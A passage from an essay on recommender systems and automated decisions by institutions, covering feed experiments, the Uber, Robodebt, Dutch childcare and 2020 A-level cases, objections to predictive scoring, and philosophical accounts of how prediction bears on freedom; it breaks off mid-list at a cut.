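The largest earlier experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, in cooperation with their owner, Meta. Guess and colleagues (2023) moved users to a chronological feed for three months, with more than 20,000 participants on each platform. The users who were moved spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw fewer uncivil posts. Their political attitudes did not change significantly. In a related experiment with about 23,000 Facebook users, Nyhan and colleagues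 (2023) reduced posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third and also found no measurable effect on attitudes.

Critics later pointed out that Meta had made emergency changes to its algorithm around the election to limit misinformation. The ordinary feed in these experiments therefore differed somewhat from the one users see at other times, which makes the result harder to apply to other years.

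Small effects over a few weeks or months are evidence against the idea that feeds quickly transform people's tastes and views. They are weaker evidence against slow influence, because a three-month experiment can't measure how ten years of recommendations might affect a teenager's taste in music, humour and politics.

Experiments that turn off an algorithmic feed may also miss effects it had while it was on. The participants on Facebook and Instagram had mostly used algorithmic feeds for years before researchers removed them. If an algorithm leads people to follow different accounts and they keep following those accounts after it is turned off, as on X, removing it will have little effect even if introducing it had a large one.

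Experiments that change the feeds of a small group also leave everyone else's feeds unchanged. The participants' friends still share what their own feeds show them, and journalists and video makers still produce what the usual algorithm promotes. Chaney and colleagues noted that Amazon and Netflix already used records of viewers' behaviour to decide what to produce. If a recommender changes which films are made, both groups in an experiment choose from the changed catalogue, so comparing the groups cannot detect this effect.

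An average can hide large effects on a few people. If a feed radicalised one user in a thousand, a sample of 20,000 would include about 20 such people, too few to change the average much.

### Do people use the controls?

Most large platforms let people correct their recommendations, for example by marking a video as "not interested", and some offer a chronological feed. If people knew about these controls and used them, and the controls worked, a recommender would restrict people's choices much less than its ranking alone would.

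Many people do not know about the controls for removing unwanted recommendations. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, surveyed 300 American adults who used YouTube, and 44% had never noticed the "not interested" button. About 83% of those who had noticed it had used it for this purpose, so slightly under half of all respondents had used the button. People seem willing to use a control once they know it exists, although the survey was small and relied on self-reports.

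It is less clear how well the controls work. In the same study, bots watched many videos on one topic and then tried to get rid of it. Using the "not interested" button removed 88% of the recommendations on that topic from the home page, on average, but had little effect on recommendations beside the videos. *Does This Button Work?* (Mozilla Foundation, 2022) reported much weaker effects among more than 20,000 volunteers who used YouTube normally. The button prevented only about 11% of similar unwanted recommendations, while "don't recommend channel" prevented about 43%. The bots had short histories and repeatedly tried to remove a single topic, whereas real people have years of history and may press the button only once.

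A switch between whole feeds is simpler, but few people may use it if it is not the default. Most participants in the X experiment were using the algorithmic feed when it began, although they could switch to the chronological one with a tap. Some no doubt preferred the algorithmic feed. The result from Facebook and Instagram, where people spent much less time on a chronological feed, suggests that many find such a feed duller or less useful. The feed without profiling that European law requires the largest platforms to offer is therefore of limited value to someone who wants different personal recommendations.

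Ashton and Franklin suggest giving people more direct control. The system would show a person what it had inferred about her, for example that she likes musicals from the 1970s, and let her correct it. If she had watched three of them with a visiting aunt, she could say so, and the system would treat them as an exception. It could also request her consent before recommending something likely to change her tastes, much as film ratings warn viewers. Ashton and Franklin admit that this would not rule out manipulation, because a recommender could also influence what a person wants to want.

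## What happens when institutions decide by score?

A Netflix subscriber can ignore a recommendation and search for another film, but people have much less choice when an institution's rule decides whether they can work, what they owe the state or which university will take them. Uber's suspension of drivers, Australia's Robodebt scheme, the Dutch childcare benefits affair and England's school grades of 2020 are among the best-documented cases. In each, an institution treated something true of many people as true of everyone, but only some used correlations that software had learned.

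### Uber's suspended drivers

Uber treated certain trip patterns as signs of fraud and low passenger ratings as a sign of poor service. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* gives the examples of an unnecessary detour that raises the fare and a trip that a driver accepts without meaning to complete it. An honest driver can produce the same patterns, for instance by driving around a closed road.

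According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software automatically suspended drivers who were flagged for suspected fraud or whose ratings were too low, and permanently removed those whose ratings stayed low. Uber, however, told Sterling that it had never automated permanent removals and that fraud suspensions were usually brief. The regulators do not specify in their summaries whether engineers wrote the fraud criteria or a model learned them from past cases.

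CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French data protection regulator, traces the case to a complaint that the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association, filed in 2020 on behalf of 171 French drivers. Nobody outside Uber knows how many other drivers lost access, because the Dutch authority has not published a count, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). Uber says it removed 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021, but this figure excludes the fraud suspensions and the other years.

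Drivers had few ways to challenge decisions made about them. Swissinfo's *‘I’ll be AI’s worst nightmare’* describes Brahim Ben Ali, a driver from near Lille who helped to organise protests in 2019 and then lost his access to Uber without explanation. He suspected that an algorithm had made the decision. He had already asked the company for the data it held about him, but he says it refused some requests and only partly met others.

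A separate group of drivers, whom Uber had accused of fraud, went to court in Amsterdam. Uber argued that a team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the case, notes that nobody from the company had spoken to the drivers or heard their side. The appeal court found in 2023 that these reviews were little more than symbolic, according to Fountain Court Chambers. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that six months later the court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for not complying.

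In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000. It handled the French complaint because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The authority found that Uber had broken the European Union's ban on fully automated decisions with serious effects, and had not told drivers enough about how it made them. The fine was about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover, and the law allows up to 4%. Uber has appealed, and no court had made a final ruling by early October. In a statement quoted in La Nación's *Uber fined nearly $1 billion by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions*, the company says it abandoned the policies years ago. The authority agrees that the violations have stopped.

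The drivers may still have to sue for compensation. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them obtain their data, is preparing a class action. Booth (2026) reports in *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm* that drivers have also started a separate collective case over the software that sets their pay.

### Australia's Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government ran a programme, popularly known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments it believed it had overpaid. The programme relied on the rule of thumb that someone who earns A$26,000 in a year earns about A$1,000 a fortnight, which is roughly true of people with steady jobs. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who advised the later public inquiry, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that it is often false for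 people with irregular work. It also fails for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

A person's benefit depended on her income in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods. The agency asked her to explain any difference between those figures and what she had reported. If she did not reply, or simply agreed that the tax office's total was right, the agency divided it evenly among the fortnights. The inquiry describes this procedure in passages republished by Self-Employed Australia, a campaign group. The agency then calculated a debt as if the averages were her actual earnings.

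Suppose a student earns A$13,000 in the first half of the tax year and nothing in the second half, when she receives a benefit for 13 fortnights and reports her income correctly. The agency spreads her earnings over all 26 fortnights, which gives A$500 each. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight, the agency calculates that she was overpaid A$175 a fortnight, or A$2,275 in total, although she owes nothing.

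Under the robodebt scheme, the government claimed A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts from more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. Those people had to prove that they did not owe the money, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier. The government used debt collectors and seized tax refunds, according to the inquiry's account in Barnold Law's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

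People could appeal to a tribunal, and some won. In 2017 one tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that averages alone could not prove a debt. The government neither challenged his rulings in a higher court nor changed its method, so a successful appeal cancelled one person's debt, but the rule still applied to everyone else.

The government stopped relying on averages in November 2019, when it conceded a test case in the Federal Court. It later agreed to refund the debts. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), the public inquiry, called the programme "neither fair nor legal" and made 57 recommendations. In June 2026 a court approved a further settlement, the largest in any Australian class action. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) estimates the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

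### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance for childcare. From 2013 it used a model that had learned from past applications which features were common among incorrect ones. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) reports that the model gave each application a risk score between 0 and 1, based on features that included income and whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.

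Officials checked the applications with the highest scores by hand. Under a second rule, which people had written, the authority usually reclaimed the whole allowance if a parent could not show that she had paid her full share of the childcare costs. A parent who had received €10,000 but could not account for €100 of her own contribution might have to repay all €10,000.

Tens of thousands of parents received such demands, many of them on low incomes or from immigrant families. The model did not flag all of them. Officials also investigated whole childminding agencies and treated every parent who used one of these agencies as a suspect. So it is hard to tell how much of the harm began with a score, but the all-or-nothing rule made it far worse whether or not a score was involved.

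Officials who checked an application saw its score but not the reasons for it, so they could not have told a parent why she was under suspicion. Parents who asked for their files sometimes received pages of blacked-out text. The authority refused payment plans to people it accused of intent or gross negligence, and many lost their savings or their homes. Going to court seldom helped, because the highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until 2019.

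A parliamentary committee concluded in *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020) that the tax authority, parliament and the courts had all failed these parents. The government resigned in January 2021 and promised each victim at least €30,000. The Dutch data protection authority had already found the use of nationality in the risk model discriminatory, and it fined the tax authority €2.75 million later that year.

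### England's A-level grades

English pupils take A-level exams at about 18, and universities offer them places if they get certain grades. In 2020 the government cancelled the exams because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Ofqual, the exam regulator, had to produce grades without them, and it relied on the fact that a school's results in a subject usually change little from year to year.

Teachers predicted a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject from best to worst. For all but small classes, Ofqual used only the ranking. It calculated the share of pupils at a school who should receive a given grade as

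*P* = *C* + *r*(*q* − *p*)

Here *C* is the share of pupils at the school who got that grade in recent years. The term *q* is the share that national data would predict for this year's pupils from their exam results at 16, and *p* is the same prediction for the earlier pupils. The proportion of this year's pupils whose earlier results Ofqual could find is *r*. The formula started from the school's past results and adjusted them if this year's pupils had been stronger or weaker at 16 than the earlier ones.

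Suppose no one at a school has recently got the top grade, A*, in physics, so *C* is 0. National data predict A* for 6% of this year's pupils and 4% of the earlier ones, and *r* is 1. The formula gives an A* share of 2%. In a class of 20, that is 0.4 of a pupil, which is too little for an A*, so the best pupil receives an A at most, even if she would have had the highest mark in the country. Ofqual's full procedure also adjusted the grade boundaries nationally, but pupils' grades still depended heavily on their school's record.

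About 39% of the grades were lower than teachers had predicted. For the smallest classes, Ofqual used the teachers' predictions because its statistics were unreliable. Teachers tended to predict generously, so this favoured schools with small classes. The share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and by about two points at comprehensives, the ordinary state secondary schools.

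Pupils could not challenge their teachers' ranking, and their school could appeal only on narrow grounds, such as an error in the data. Thousands protested, and four days after the results came out the government gave every pupil the teacher's grade if it was higher. By then some universities had filled their courses. After the reversal, the share of A and A* grades was about 38%, up from about 25% the year before, which made it harder to compare these pupils with those of other years.

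Some method of this kind would have been hard to avoid, since the alternative was to trust teachers with different standards. The Office for Statistics Regulation reviewed the episode in *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) and accepted that Ofqual had faced a very difficult task. But a model that kept the national total of each grade about right could still give many pupils the wrong grade. In Ofqual's tests on the 2019 results, the predicted grade was exactly right for only about six pupils in ten.

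### Seven objections to predictive decisions

Only the Dutch risk model clearly fits the critics' first premise, that automated systems learn correlations. Ofqual used learned statistical links between exam results at 16 and 18, but people decided to tie each school's grades to its past results. In Robodebt, officials wrote the averaging rule themselves, without machine learning. The Australian student with the false debt needed someone to check her payslips, and better machine learning would not have helped her.

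*Against Predictive Optimization*, by Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan, concerns a narrower class of systems. They define predictive optimisation as using machine learning to predict a person's future and making decisions about that person based on the prediction. They examined eight uses, including bail, hiring, lending and screening families for child abuse, and repeatedly found the same seven problems.

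**Prediction and intervention.** Even an accurate prediction may not show what to do. A defendant might be likely to miss his court date because he has no car. Detaining him would ensure that he appears, but a bus ticket might also get him there, and the risk score does not compare the two options. The hospital in the radiotherapy example made a similar mistake by predicting who would survive instead of whom the treatment would help.

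As in the asthma case, a model may predict something other than what the institution needs to know. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied software that American hospitals used to find patients who needed extra care. The software predicted how much each patient would cost, but the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients received lower scores for the same level of illness. Correcting for this would have raised the proportion of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

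The people in the training data may differ from those the institution later judges. A bail tool built on records from many American counties can overstate how dangerous defendants are in a county with little crime. A model that works well one year may also fail after the law or the economy changes.

**Limits to prediction.** Much of what happens to people may not be predictable. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) gave 160 research teams thousands of facts about more than 4,000 American families and asked them to predict outcomes such as a child's school grades or the family's eviction. The best models were only slightly better than a simple formula with four variables. More data might help with some outcomes, but data can't include illnesses, strokes of luck or chance meetings that haven't happened yet.

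Predictions are often less accurate for some groups than for others, and adjusting the software cannot remove the causes. Suppose applicants from a poor district default more often because they have no savings. A lender could relax its cut-off for them until it refused them only as often as other applicants. Some of the extra borrowers would then default, leaving them with debts and a worse credit record, and the district would be as poor as before.

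Institutions adopt predictive systems partly to save staff time, but a real right of appeal uses up the time saved. A prediction is also harder to contest than a fact. The Australian student could show her payslips, but a loan applicant cannot prove that she will not default next year.

People game a score by changing their behaviour to suit it. In 2021 journalists at Bayerischer Rundfunk, a German broadcaster, found that putting a bookshelf behind an applicant changed the personality scores that a video interview program gave her. Applicants who know this can change their scores without becoming better employees.

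Several of these problems also occur without software. A judge who sets bail predicts the future from weak evidence, and job applicants dressed up for interviews long before machines scored them. Wang and colleagues argue that because developers justify predictive systems by promising accuracy, fairness and efficiency, they should have to show that their product delivers all three despite the seven problems. That seems reasonable where a decision can deprive someone of a job or a home. The paper does not claim that every predictive system is worse than the process it replaces, and its argument leaves open how much better a human would do.

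### When many institutions use the same model

Whatever their accuracy, officials have the advantage that there are many of them and they make different mistakes. Shared software removes this advantage, as in Cen and Raghavan's example of the job applicant.

Suppose well-qualified people apply to the same five employers, and each employer wrongly refuses 20% of them. If the employers judge independently, the probability that all five refuse a given person is 0.2⁵, or 0.032%. If they use identical software, they all refuse the same people, and the probability is 20%.

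| | Independent judgements | Identical software |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals by all employers together | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People with at least one offer | more than 999 | 800 |
| People with no offer | fewer than 1 | 200 |

Each employer is equally accurate in both columns, so an audit of any single employer would find no difference. Finding the 200 people with no offer would require records that track applicants across employers. If four employers used the software and the fifth judged independently, the number with no offer would fall from 200 to 40, because the fifth would accept 80% of the people the others had refused.

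Creel and Hellman (2022) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that an arbitrary rule becomes seriously wrong when it is applied across a whole industry, because it can then shut people out of that industry. A single employer who rejects people for a silly reason does them limited harm.

Employers may also lose when they all use the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare*, modelled firms that choose in turn from the same pool of applicants. They proved that the firms can together hire worse employees by sharing an algorithm than by each using its own judgement, even if the algorithm is more accurate. When the shared ranking puts a weak candidate near the top, a firm that chooses later has no independent assessment to correct the error. Each firm can still do better by using the algorithm, given what the others do, so competition does not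 necessarily solve the problem.

The independent column in the table is idealised, because human employers often share the same prejudices, and an applicant with a foreign name may meet them everywhere. Real systems, on the other hand, are rarely identical. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) examined competing commercial programs that recognise speech, images or the mood of a text, and found that all the programs failed on the same input more often than they would have if their errors were independent. However, these programs did not decide about jobs or loans, where overlapping errors would matter most.

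England's grades are a clearer case. One formula set pupils' grades across the whole country, and nearly every university relied on them. A pupil who got a B instead of an A could miss a place at every university that required an A, because none of them had a separate measure of her ability. A driver whom Uber suspends by mistake can at least try a competitor, if there is one in his city and he can afford to wait for its approval.

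### The case for statistical rules

Defenders of statistical rules point out that the officials who would otherwise decide have limited time and fallible judgment. Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007), in *Refugee Roulette*, found that one immigration judge in Miami granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another in the same court to 88%. The outcome of a case there depended heavily on which judge heard it, an arbitrary rule that applicants could not see or contest.

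Human judgement is also often less accurate than a formula. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) combined 136 studies that compared the predictions of doctors, psychologists and other experts with those of formulas. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and the experts were clearly better in only a small minority of studies. A formula also gives the same answer every time it is given the same case, and an outsider can test it on thousands of cases, which nobody can do with a judge.

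*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known evidence on a decision about physical freedom. It uses the records of more than 750,000 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. A judge had to decide whether each defendant could go home before trial, and New York law required judges to consider only whether the defendant would return to court. The researchers trained a model to predict this from the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, but not race.

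Comparing the model with the judges is difficult because nobody knows whether the people in jail would have come back to court, just as a bank doesn't know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid their loans. Kleinberg and colleagues addressed this by comparing lenient and strict judges, who hear similar cases because cases are assigned largely by chance. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each hear 100 cases. The lenient judge releases 90 people, 14 of whom miss court, and the strict judge releases 80, 11 of whom miss court. The researchers use the model to pick the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 and count them as jailed. If seven of those ten missed court, only seven of the remaining 80 did, compared with 11 of the strict judge's 80. This method needs no guesses about people in jail, because the lenient judge released all 90 and the court knows which of them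 came back.

In a broader simulation, which did need such guesses, the model could either reduce missed court dates by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people as the judges did, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in missed court dates. It could also reduce the share of Black and Hispanic defendants in jail without losing these gains. A second model, built to imitate the judges' decisions, also did better than the judges. This suggests that the judges were inconsistent and often reacted to things that had little to do with risk.

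A reduction of 42% would let thousands of people stay at home with their families and keep their jobs. This evidence suggests that a statistical rule could leave people with more choices than human discretion does, which is a serious problem for the critics' argument.

The gains, however, come from a simulation in which the model alone decides, whereas real judges see a score and can depart from it. Judges may also have had aims that the main comparison ignored, such as preventing violence or letting a parent look after her children. Kleinberg and colleagues tested several of these, including violent crime, and still found gains, but they could not test aims that the data did not record. They also had to measure new crimes by arrests, which depend partly on where the police patrol. New York has since changed its bail laws, so the old records may be a poor guide to present defendants.

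The study also does not justify every score. Kleinberg and colleagues had a clearly recorded outcome, hundreds of thousands of cases and a careful comparison with the people who had been making the decisions. The Australian government had nothing similar for Robodebt, which replaced the practice of asking employers what they had actually paid.

Even the New York model would have been wrong about many individuals. The judges released nearly half of the defendants it placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56% of those released missed court. A rule that jailed everyone in the riskiest 1% would have prevented those absences, but it would also have jailed the other 44%, who came back to court.

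## Is a person less free because a system has predicted them?

The New York model could identify a group of released defendants of whom 56% missed court. A judge can learn something about the group from that figure, but her knowledge does not obviously make any member less free to turn up. People argued about a similar question in the nineteenth century, after European governments began to publish yearly counts of crimes, marriages and suicides.

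### Statistical fatalism

Astronomers who measured the position of the same star got slightly different results and treated the differences as errors around one true position. The Belgian astronomer Adolphe Quetelet found that people's heights and weights clustered around a central value in the same way, as Wall (2008) recounts in *How John Venn's attempt to refute historical determinism with probability theory*. In an 1835 book, Quetelet inferred that nature had a model human being, the "average man", from whom individuals deviate. He had expected regularity in bodies but was surprised to find it in behaviour too. The number of suicides in Paris and London hardly changed from year to year, and people were most likely to commit murder at about 25.

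The English historian Henry Thomas Buckle drew a stronger conclusion in his *History of Civilization in England*, which began to appear in 1857. He argued that the number of marriages depended on wages and the price of corn, not on personal feelings. Even the proportion of letters that people posted without an address was the same every year. He wrote that as long as social conditions stay the same, "a certain number of persons must put an end to their own life", and he thought neither love of life nor fear of the next world could check this law.

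If the number of crimes is fixed in advance, the people who commit them seem to have no choice. Hacking (1990), in *Society prepares the crimes*, calls this puzzle "statistical fatalism". He quotes an 1860 London address that rejected the fatalist conclusion. Deaths in mines follow a regular pattern, but the pattern changes if the owners install ventilation, and the speaker thought people could change the pattern of crime in a similar way. Hacking remarks that such control over a population seems to reduce its freedom, yet the Victorians worried about the metaphysics rather than about who would do the controlling.

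### Venn's reply to Buckle

The English logician John Venn answered Buckle in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. In the chapter *Statistics as Applied to Human Action*, Venn accepts that about 250 people a year had killed themselves in London. We can reasonably infer that about 250 will do so next year, though the inference could be wrong. But it does not follow that anyone *must* do so, as Buckle had claimed. Venn thought that people who say "must" here confuse their own certainty about what will happen with compulsion of the people they are describing.

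The number of letters posted without an address can stay steady from year to year without anyone being forced to forget. To put invented numbers on Buckle's example, suppose people in a city post 2.5 million letters a year, and each writer independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of forgetting the address. The post office should expect 250 such letters a year, and in about 95% of years it will receive between 219 and 281. If one writer checks her envelope and adds the address, the total falls by one, and nobody else has to forget in her place.

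Venn also objected to the idea that effort cannot change such figures. Fatalists admit that a few people could act differently, but say that the effect would be too small to matter. If many people acted differently, the effect would be large, but fatalists refuse to consider this because it contradicts the figures. Their argument assumes that people will go on behaving as before, which is the point in dispute.

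Venn believed that human actions have causes and that the same circumstances always have the same consequences. He distinguished this from fatalism, the belief that an event that depends partly on human effort will happen whatever people do. Wall calls Venn's position "muddled doubletalk", because Venn wanted both a nature governed by laws and sinners who could have chosen otherwise. Wall is right that Venn did not prove that anyone has free will, but Venn's narrower claim does not depend on free will. A steady total does not show that anyone was compelled, because the total could be steady whether or not something determined each act in advance.

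The same reasoning applies to predictions about one person. Suppose a woman's friend writes "tea", seals it in an envelope, and then watches her order tea. She could have ordered anything else on the menu, and burning the envelope beforehand would not have given her more options. If her upbringing or her brain had already determined her order, it would have done so without the envelope. A successful prediction may be evidence that something limits a person's choices, but making the prediction doesn't remove any of them.

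If her friend tells her the prediction, however, she might order coffee to prove it wrong. Venn saw this problem long before economists debated public forecasts. His example was the biblical prophet Jonah, who announced that Nineveh would be destroyed. Its people repented, and God spared them. If Jonah had announced that they would repent and survive, they might not have repented. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon later showed that numerical forecasts can avoid this contradiction, so Venn overstated the case when he claimed that every public forecast of human conduct faced it. But Jonah had only two forecasts to choose from, and the people's response could have made either one false.

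### A refused applicant

Suppose a baker who has never missed a payment asks a bank for €10,000 to buy a delivery van. She rents her home, opened her bakery a year ago, and has lived at three addresses in five years. The bank has records of 1,000 past borrowers with these three features, 140 of whom defaulted. Its software therefore estimates her risk of default at 14% and refuses her automatically, because the cut-off is 10%.

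The 14% figure did not affect her until the bank used it to refuse her. Three accounts of freedom differ on whether that refusal makes her less free.

Option freedom is the range of actions open to a person. On this account, the baker is less free if she can no longer buy the van.

Non-domination means not being subject to someone else's unchecked power. The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit, who developed the idea in *Republicanism* (1997), uses the example of a slave with a kind master. The master never interferes, so the slave can do much as he likes, but the slave is still unfree because the master could interfere at any moment. On this view, the test is whether anyone can hold the bank to account for how it treats the baker.

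Autonomy here means a person's ability to define who she is and what she is trying to do. Aizenberg and van den Hoven (2020), in *Designing for Human Rights in AI*, describe it as autonomy over one's own representation. They argue that institutions violate it when they judge people by what an algorithm infers they might do or become, rather than by what they have done and intend to do. They call this "data determinism". On this account, the bank wrongs the baker by judging her on other people's loan defaults instead of her own record and plans.

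The accounts agree if she has no other lender and no way to appeal. They come apart when the details change.

| What happens to the baker | Option freedom | Non-domination | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank refuses her, and she has no other lender and no appeal | Less free | Less free | Less free |
| The same, but she would in fact have defaulted | Less free now, perhaps freer later | Less free | Less free |
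| Another lender offers her the same terms | Hardly affected | Hardly affected | Slightly less free |
| An independent body hears her case and upholds the refusal | Less free | Not less free | Depends on whether it considered her reasons |
| The bank lends to her and can recall the loan if her score falls, but never does | Not less free | Less free | Not less free, unless she starts living by the score |

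A correct refusal still stops her from buying the van, but it also saves her from a debt that could have closed the bakery. Judging her option freedom therefore means comparing what she loses today with what she would have lost later. The other two accounts don't need this comparison, because a bank can be right about a customer without answering to anyone or listening to her.

If another lender accepts her, she gets her van and can ignore the first bank. This protects her only if lenders do not all buy the same score.

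Option freedom and non-domination disagree most about the bank's unused power to recall the loan. Xcel's customers in Colorado were in a similar position for six years, because they could override any adjustment the company made until the day it locked their thermostats. A defender of option freedom can argue that a power matters only in proportion to the chance that someone will use it. Pettit would answer that the baker still has to stay on good terms with the bank, and that this dependence is itself a loss.

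Neither of these accounts objects to prediction itself. A loan officer who refuses the baker because he dislikes her hat closes the same option as the software, and he dominates her at least as much if nobody reviews his decisions. Only the autonomy account treats judgement by resemblance as wrong in itself. But if the baker had resembled past borrowers who repaid, she would probably not have complained, even though the bank would have lent to her for reasons that had just as little to do with her own plans. Perhaps people willingly give up some control over how others see them in exchange for a loan. Or perhaps most of the wrong lies in the refusal, and the lack of a hearing makes it worse.

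### Acting on what people might do

The Belgian legal philosopher Antoinette Rouvroy argues that correlations give institutions a new way to govern that bypasses the person altogether. In *The end(s) of critique* (2013), she calls the underlying kind of knowledge "data behaviourism", which means predicting what people will do from records of behaviour, without considering their motives or what they say about themselves.

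She contrasts this with government by law. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham divided a legal command into two parts, an instruction to citizens and an instruction to a judge to punish those who disobey. The threat of punishment gives citizens a reason to obey, but they can weigh it and still break the law. If they do, a court calls them to explain themselves, and they can contest the charge or even the law.

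According to Rouvroy, an institution that governs by profiles acts before a person has done anything to explain. It changes her surroundings so that some actions become impossible or never occur to her, or it sends alerts that prompt her to react by reflex instead of deciding. It targets what people could do, and it doesn't need to ask them why they would do it. Rouvroy therefore defends the slowness of courts, which critics usually see as a weakness. Delay gives people time to argue about what happened and what the rule should be.

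The bank's refusal fits this description well. The law of debt allows the baker to borrow, and it penalises her if she fails to repay. The bank's rule stops her from defaulting by stopping her from borrowing, so she also loses the chance to repay the loan and to point to her conduct under it.

But much of the contrast has nothing to do with correlations. Ticket inspectors leave a passenger free to travel without paying and risk a fine, whereas a locked gate removes that option without predicting anything. Governments also prevent things by law, for example when they refuse someone a driving licence or detain a defendant before trial. Conversely, a system that learns from data may still let people disobey, as speed assistance does when the driver can override it by pressing the accelerator harder. Rouvroy's distinction between threatening people and preventing them from acting is real, but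 an institution can do either with or without machine learning.

In her view, profiling appeals to institutions precisely because people seem too varied and too mobile to understand. She does not claim that people have become predictable in the way Quetelet and Buckle supposed. She also sets aside whether the predictions are accurate, so evidence of their errors would not refute her. Her chapter is theoretical and does not measure how many decisions institutions now make by profiling.

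Rouvroy also suggests that profiling may put less pressure on people to conform than visible surveillance does, because people cannot adjust to a norm they cannot see. Aizenberg and van den Hoven expect the opposite at work, where employees who cannot contest a performance score have to fit the algorithm's model of a good employee, whatever their own personality. Both may be right about different systems. Uber's drivers knew that passengers were rating them and put up with abuse to protect their ratings, while the baker did not know that moving house would count against her.

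### Persons as risks

*The Person as Risk, The Person at Risk* (van den Hoven and Manders-Huits, 2008) makes the autonomy objection more precise. It describes a common practice in policing, insurance, medicine and marketing of characterising people by the probability that they will commit a crime, have an accident or buy a product. Aizenberg and van den Hoven call the resulting harm "statistical dehumanization".

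Van den Hoven and Manders-Huits argue that such a description leaves out both that people act for moral reasons and how they present themselves, including their ideals and their own view of what they have done. Drawing on the philosopher Bernard Williams, they argue that people need to be able to identify, to some extent, with the way others represent them.

Suppose the baker's "three addresses in five years" came from moving twice to look after her dying father. She sees the moves as evidence that she keeps her commitments, but the bank's model uses them as a sign of instability. Correcting the data would not help her, because the record is accurate.

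Knowing the reason for a borrower's moves might not help a bank predict whether she will default. People who moved to care for a parent may default just as often as others who moved, since caring for someone is expensive. She could then still object that the bank never considered her reasons, and a more accurate model would not address that objection. A court surely owes this attention to someone it is about to imprison, and a shop surely doesn't owe it to someone it declines to send a discount voucher, but it is less clear why a bank would owe it to a borrower.

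Van den Hoven and Manders-Huits accept that statistical descriptions are very useful in science. An epidemiologist who finds that bakers often develop asthma does not affect any particular baker. The problem begins when an insurer turns the finding into a fixed category and charges every baker more. The pneumonia score came to affect patients in the same way, when a correlation was turned into a decision rule.

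### Does every decision generalise?

Schauer argues in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that the demand to treat people as individuals, which many people would make of the bank in the baker's case, is less clear than it sounds, because individual tests also rely on generalisations. One of his examples is the American rule that forced airline pilots to retire at 60. Many pilots of 61 were fit to fly, so it seemed fairer to test each pilot. But a heart test relies on the generalisation that people with certain readings are more likely to fall ill in the cockpit, and some pilots who fail it would have flown safely for years. The test may be better than the age rule, but it still uses data about other people to predict a pilot's health.

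The same is true of a loan officer who interviews the baker. He may be impressed that her first year's accounts are in perfect order, because in his experience organised people repay. He is also comparing her with past borrowers, but he has seen fewer of them and remembers them selectively.

Schauer thinks that some accurate generalisations, particularly those based on race, can be wrong to use, partly because people give them too much weight and because their use can deepen a group's exclusion. But his argument does show that generalising about someone is not always an injury. If it were, nobody could make any decision under uncertainty without injuring people.

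The interview differs from the software because the officer can ask why the baker moved house and take account of an answer that no form anticipated. Most models have fixed inputs, as Cen and Raghavan point out, so they cannot use a fact that has no place in the training data. The officer may use the extra information badly, and the evidence on bail and medical predictions suggests that people often do. The baker therefore faces a choice between an interview in which she can explain her circumstances and software that may be more accurate.

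Defenders of rules also argue that rules make people freer. The Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that a government bound by rules announced in advance lets people foresee how it will use its power and plan their lives accordingly. If the bank published a rule that it lends only to businesses at least two years old, the baker could wait a year and apply again. She would have fewer options in the meantime, but she could count on being able to borrow later, and no official could turn her away on a whim.

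This is a good argument for rules that people can know and satisfy. It applies less well to a learned score, which the bank may keep secret and change every time it retrains the model. Publishing how the score works would not be enough to solve the problem, because some conditions are beyond a person's control. The baker cannot change how past borrowers behaved, just as English pupils could not change their school's old exam results.

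### The right to be an exception

Cen and Raghavan propose a "right to be an exception to a data-driven rule". Institutions could still generalise, but a bank could no longer presume that a rule suits the baker just because it is accurate on average. It would have to take reasonable care to rule out that she is an exception, and to take more care the more a refusal could harm her.

They base the right on dignity, meaning respect for what is particular about each person, and find a precedent in American criminal law. In 1976 the US Supreme Court struck down mandatory death sentences in *Woodson v. North Carolina*. It held that before imposing a death sentence, a court must consider the offender's character and record and the circumstances of the crime.

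The right would require the bank to do three things before it used its model:

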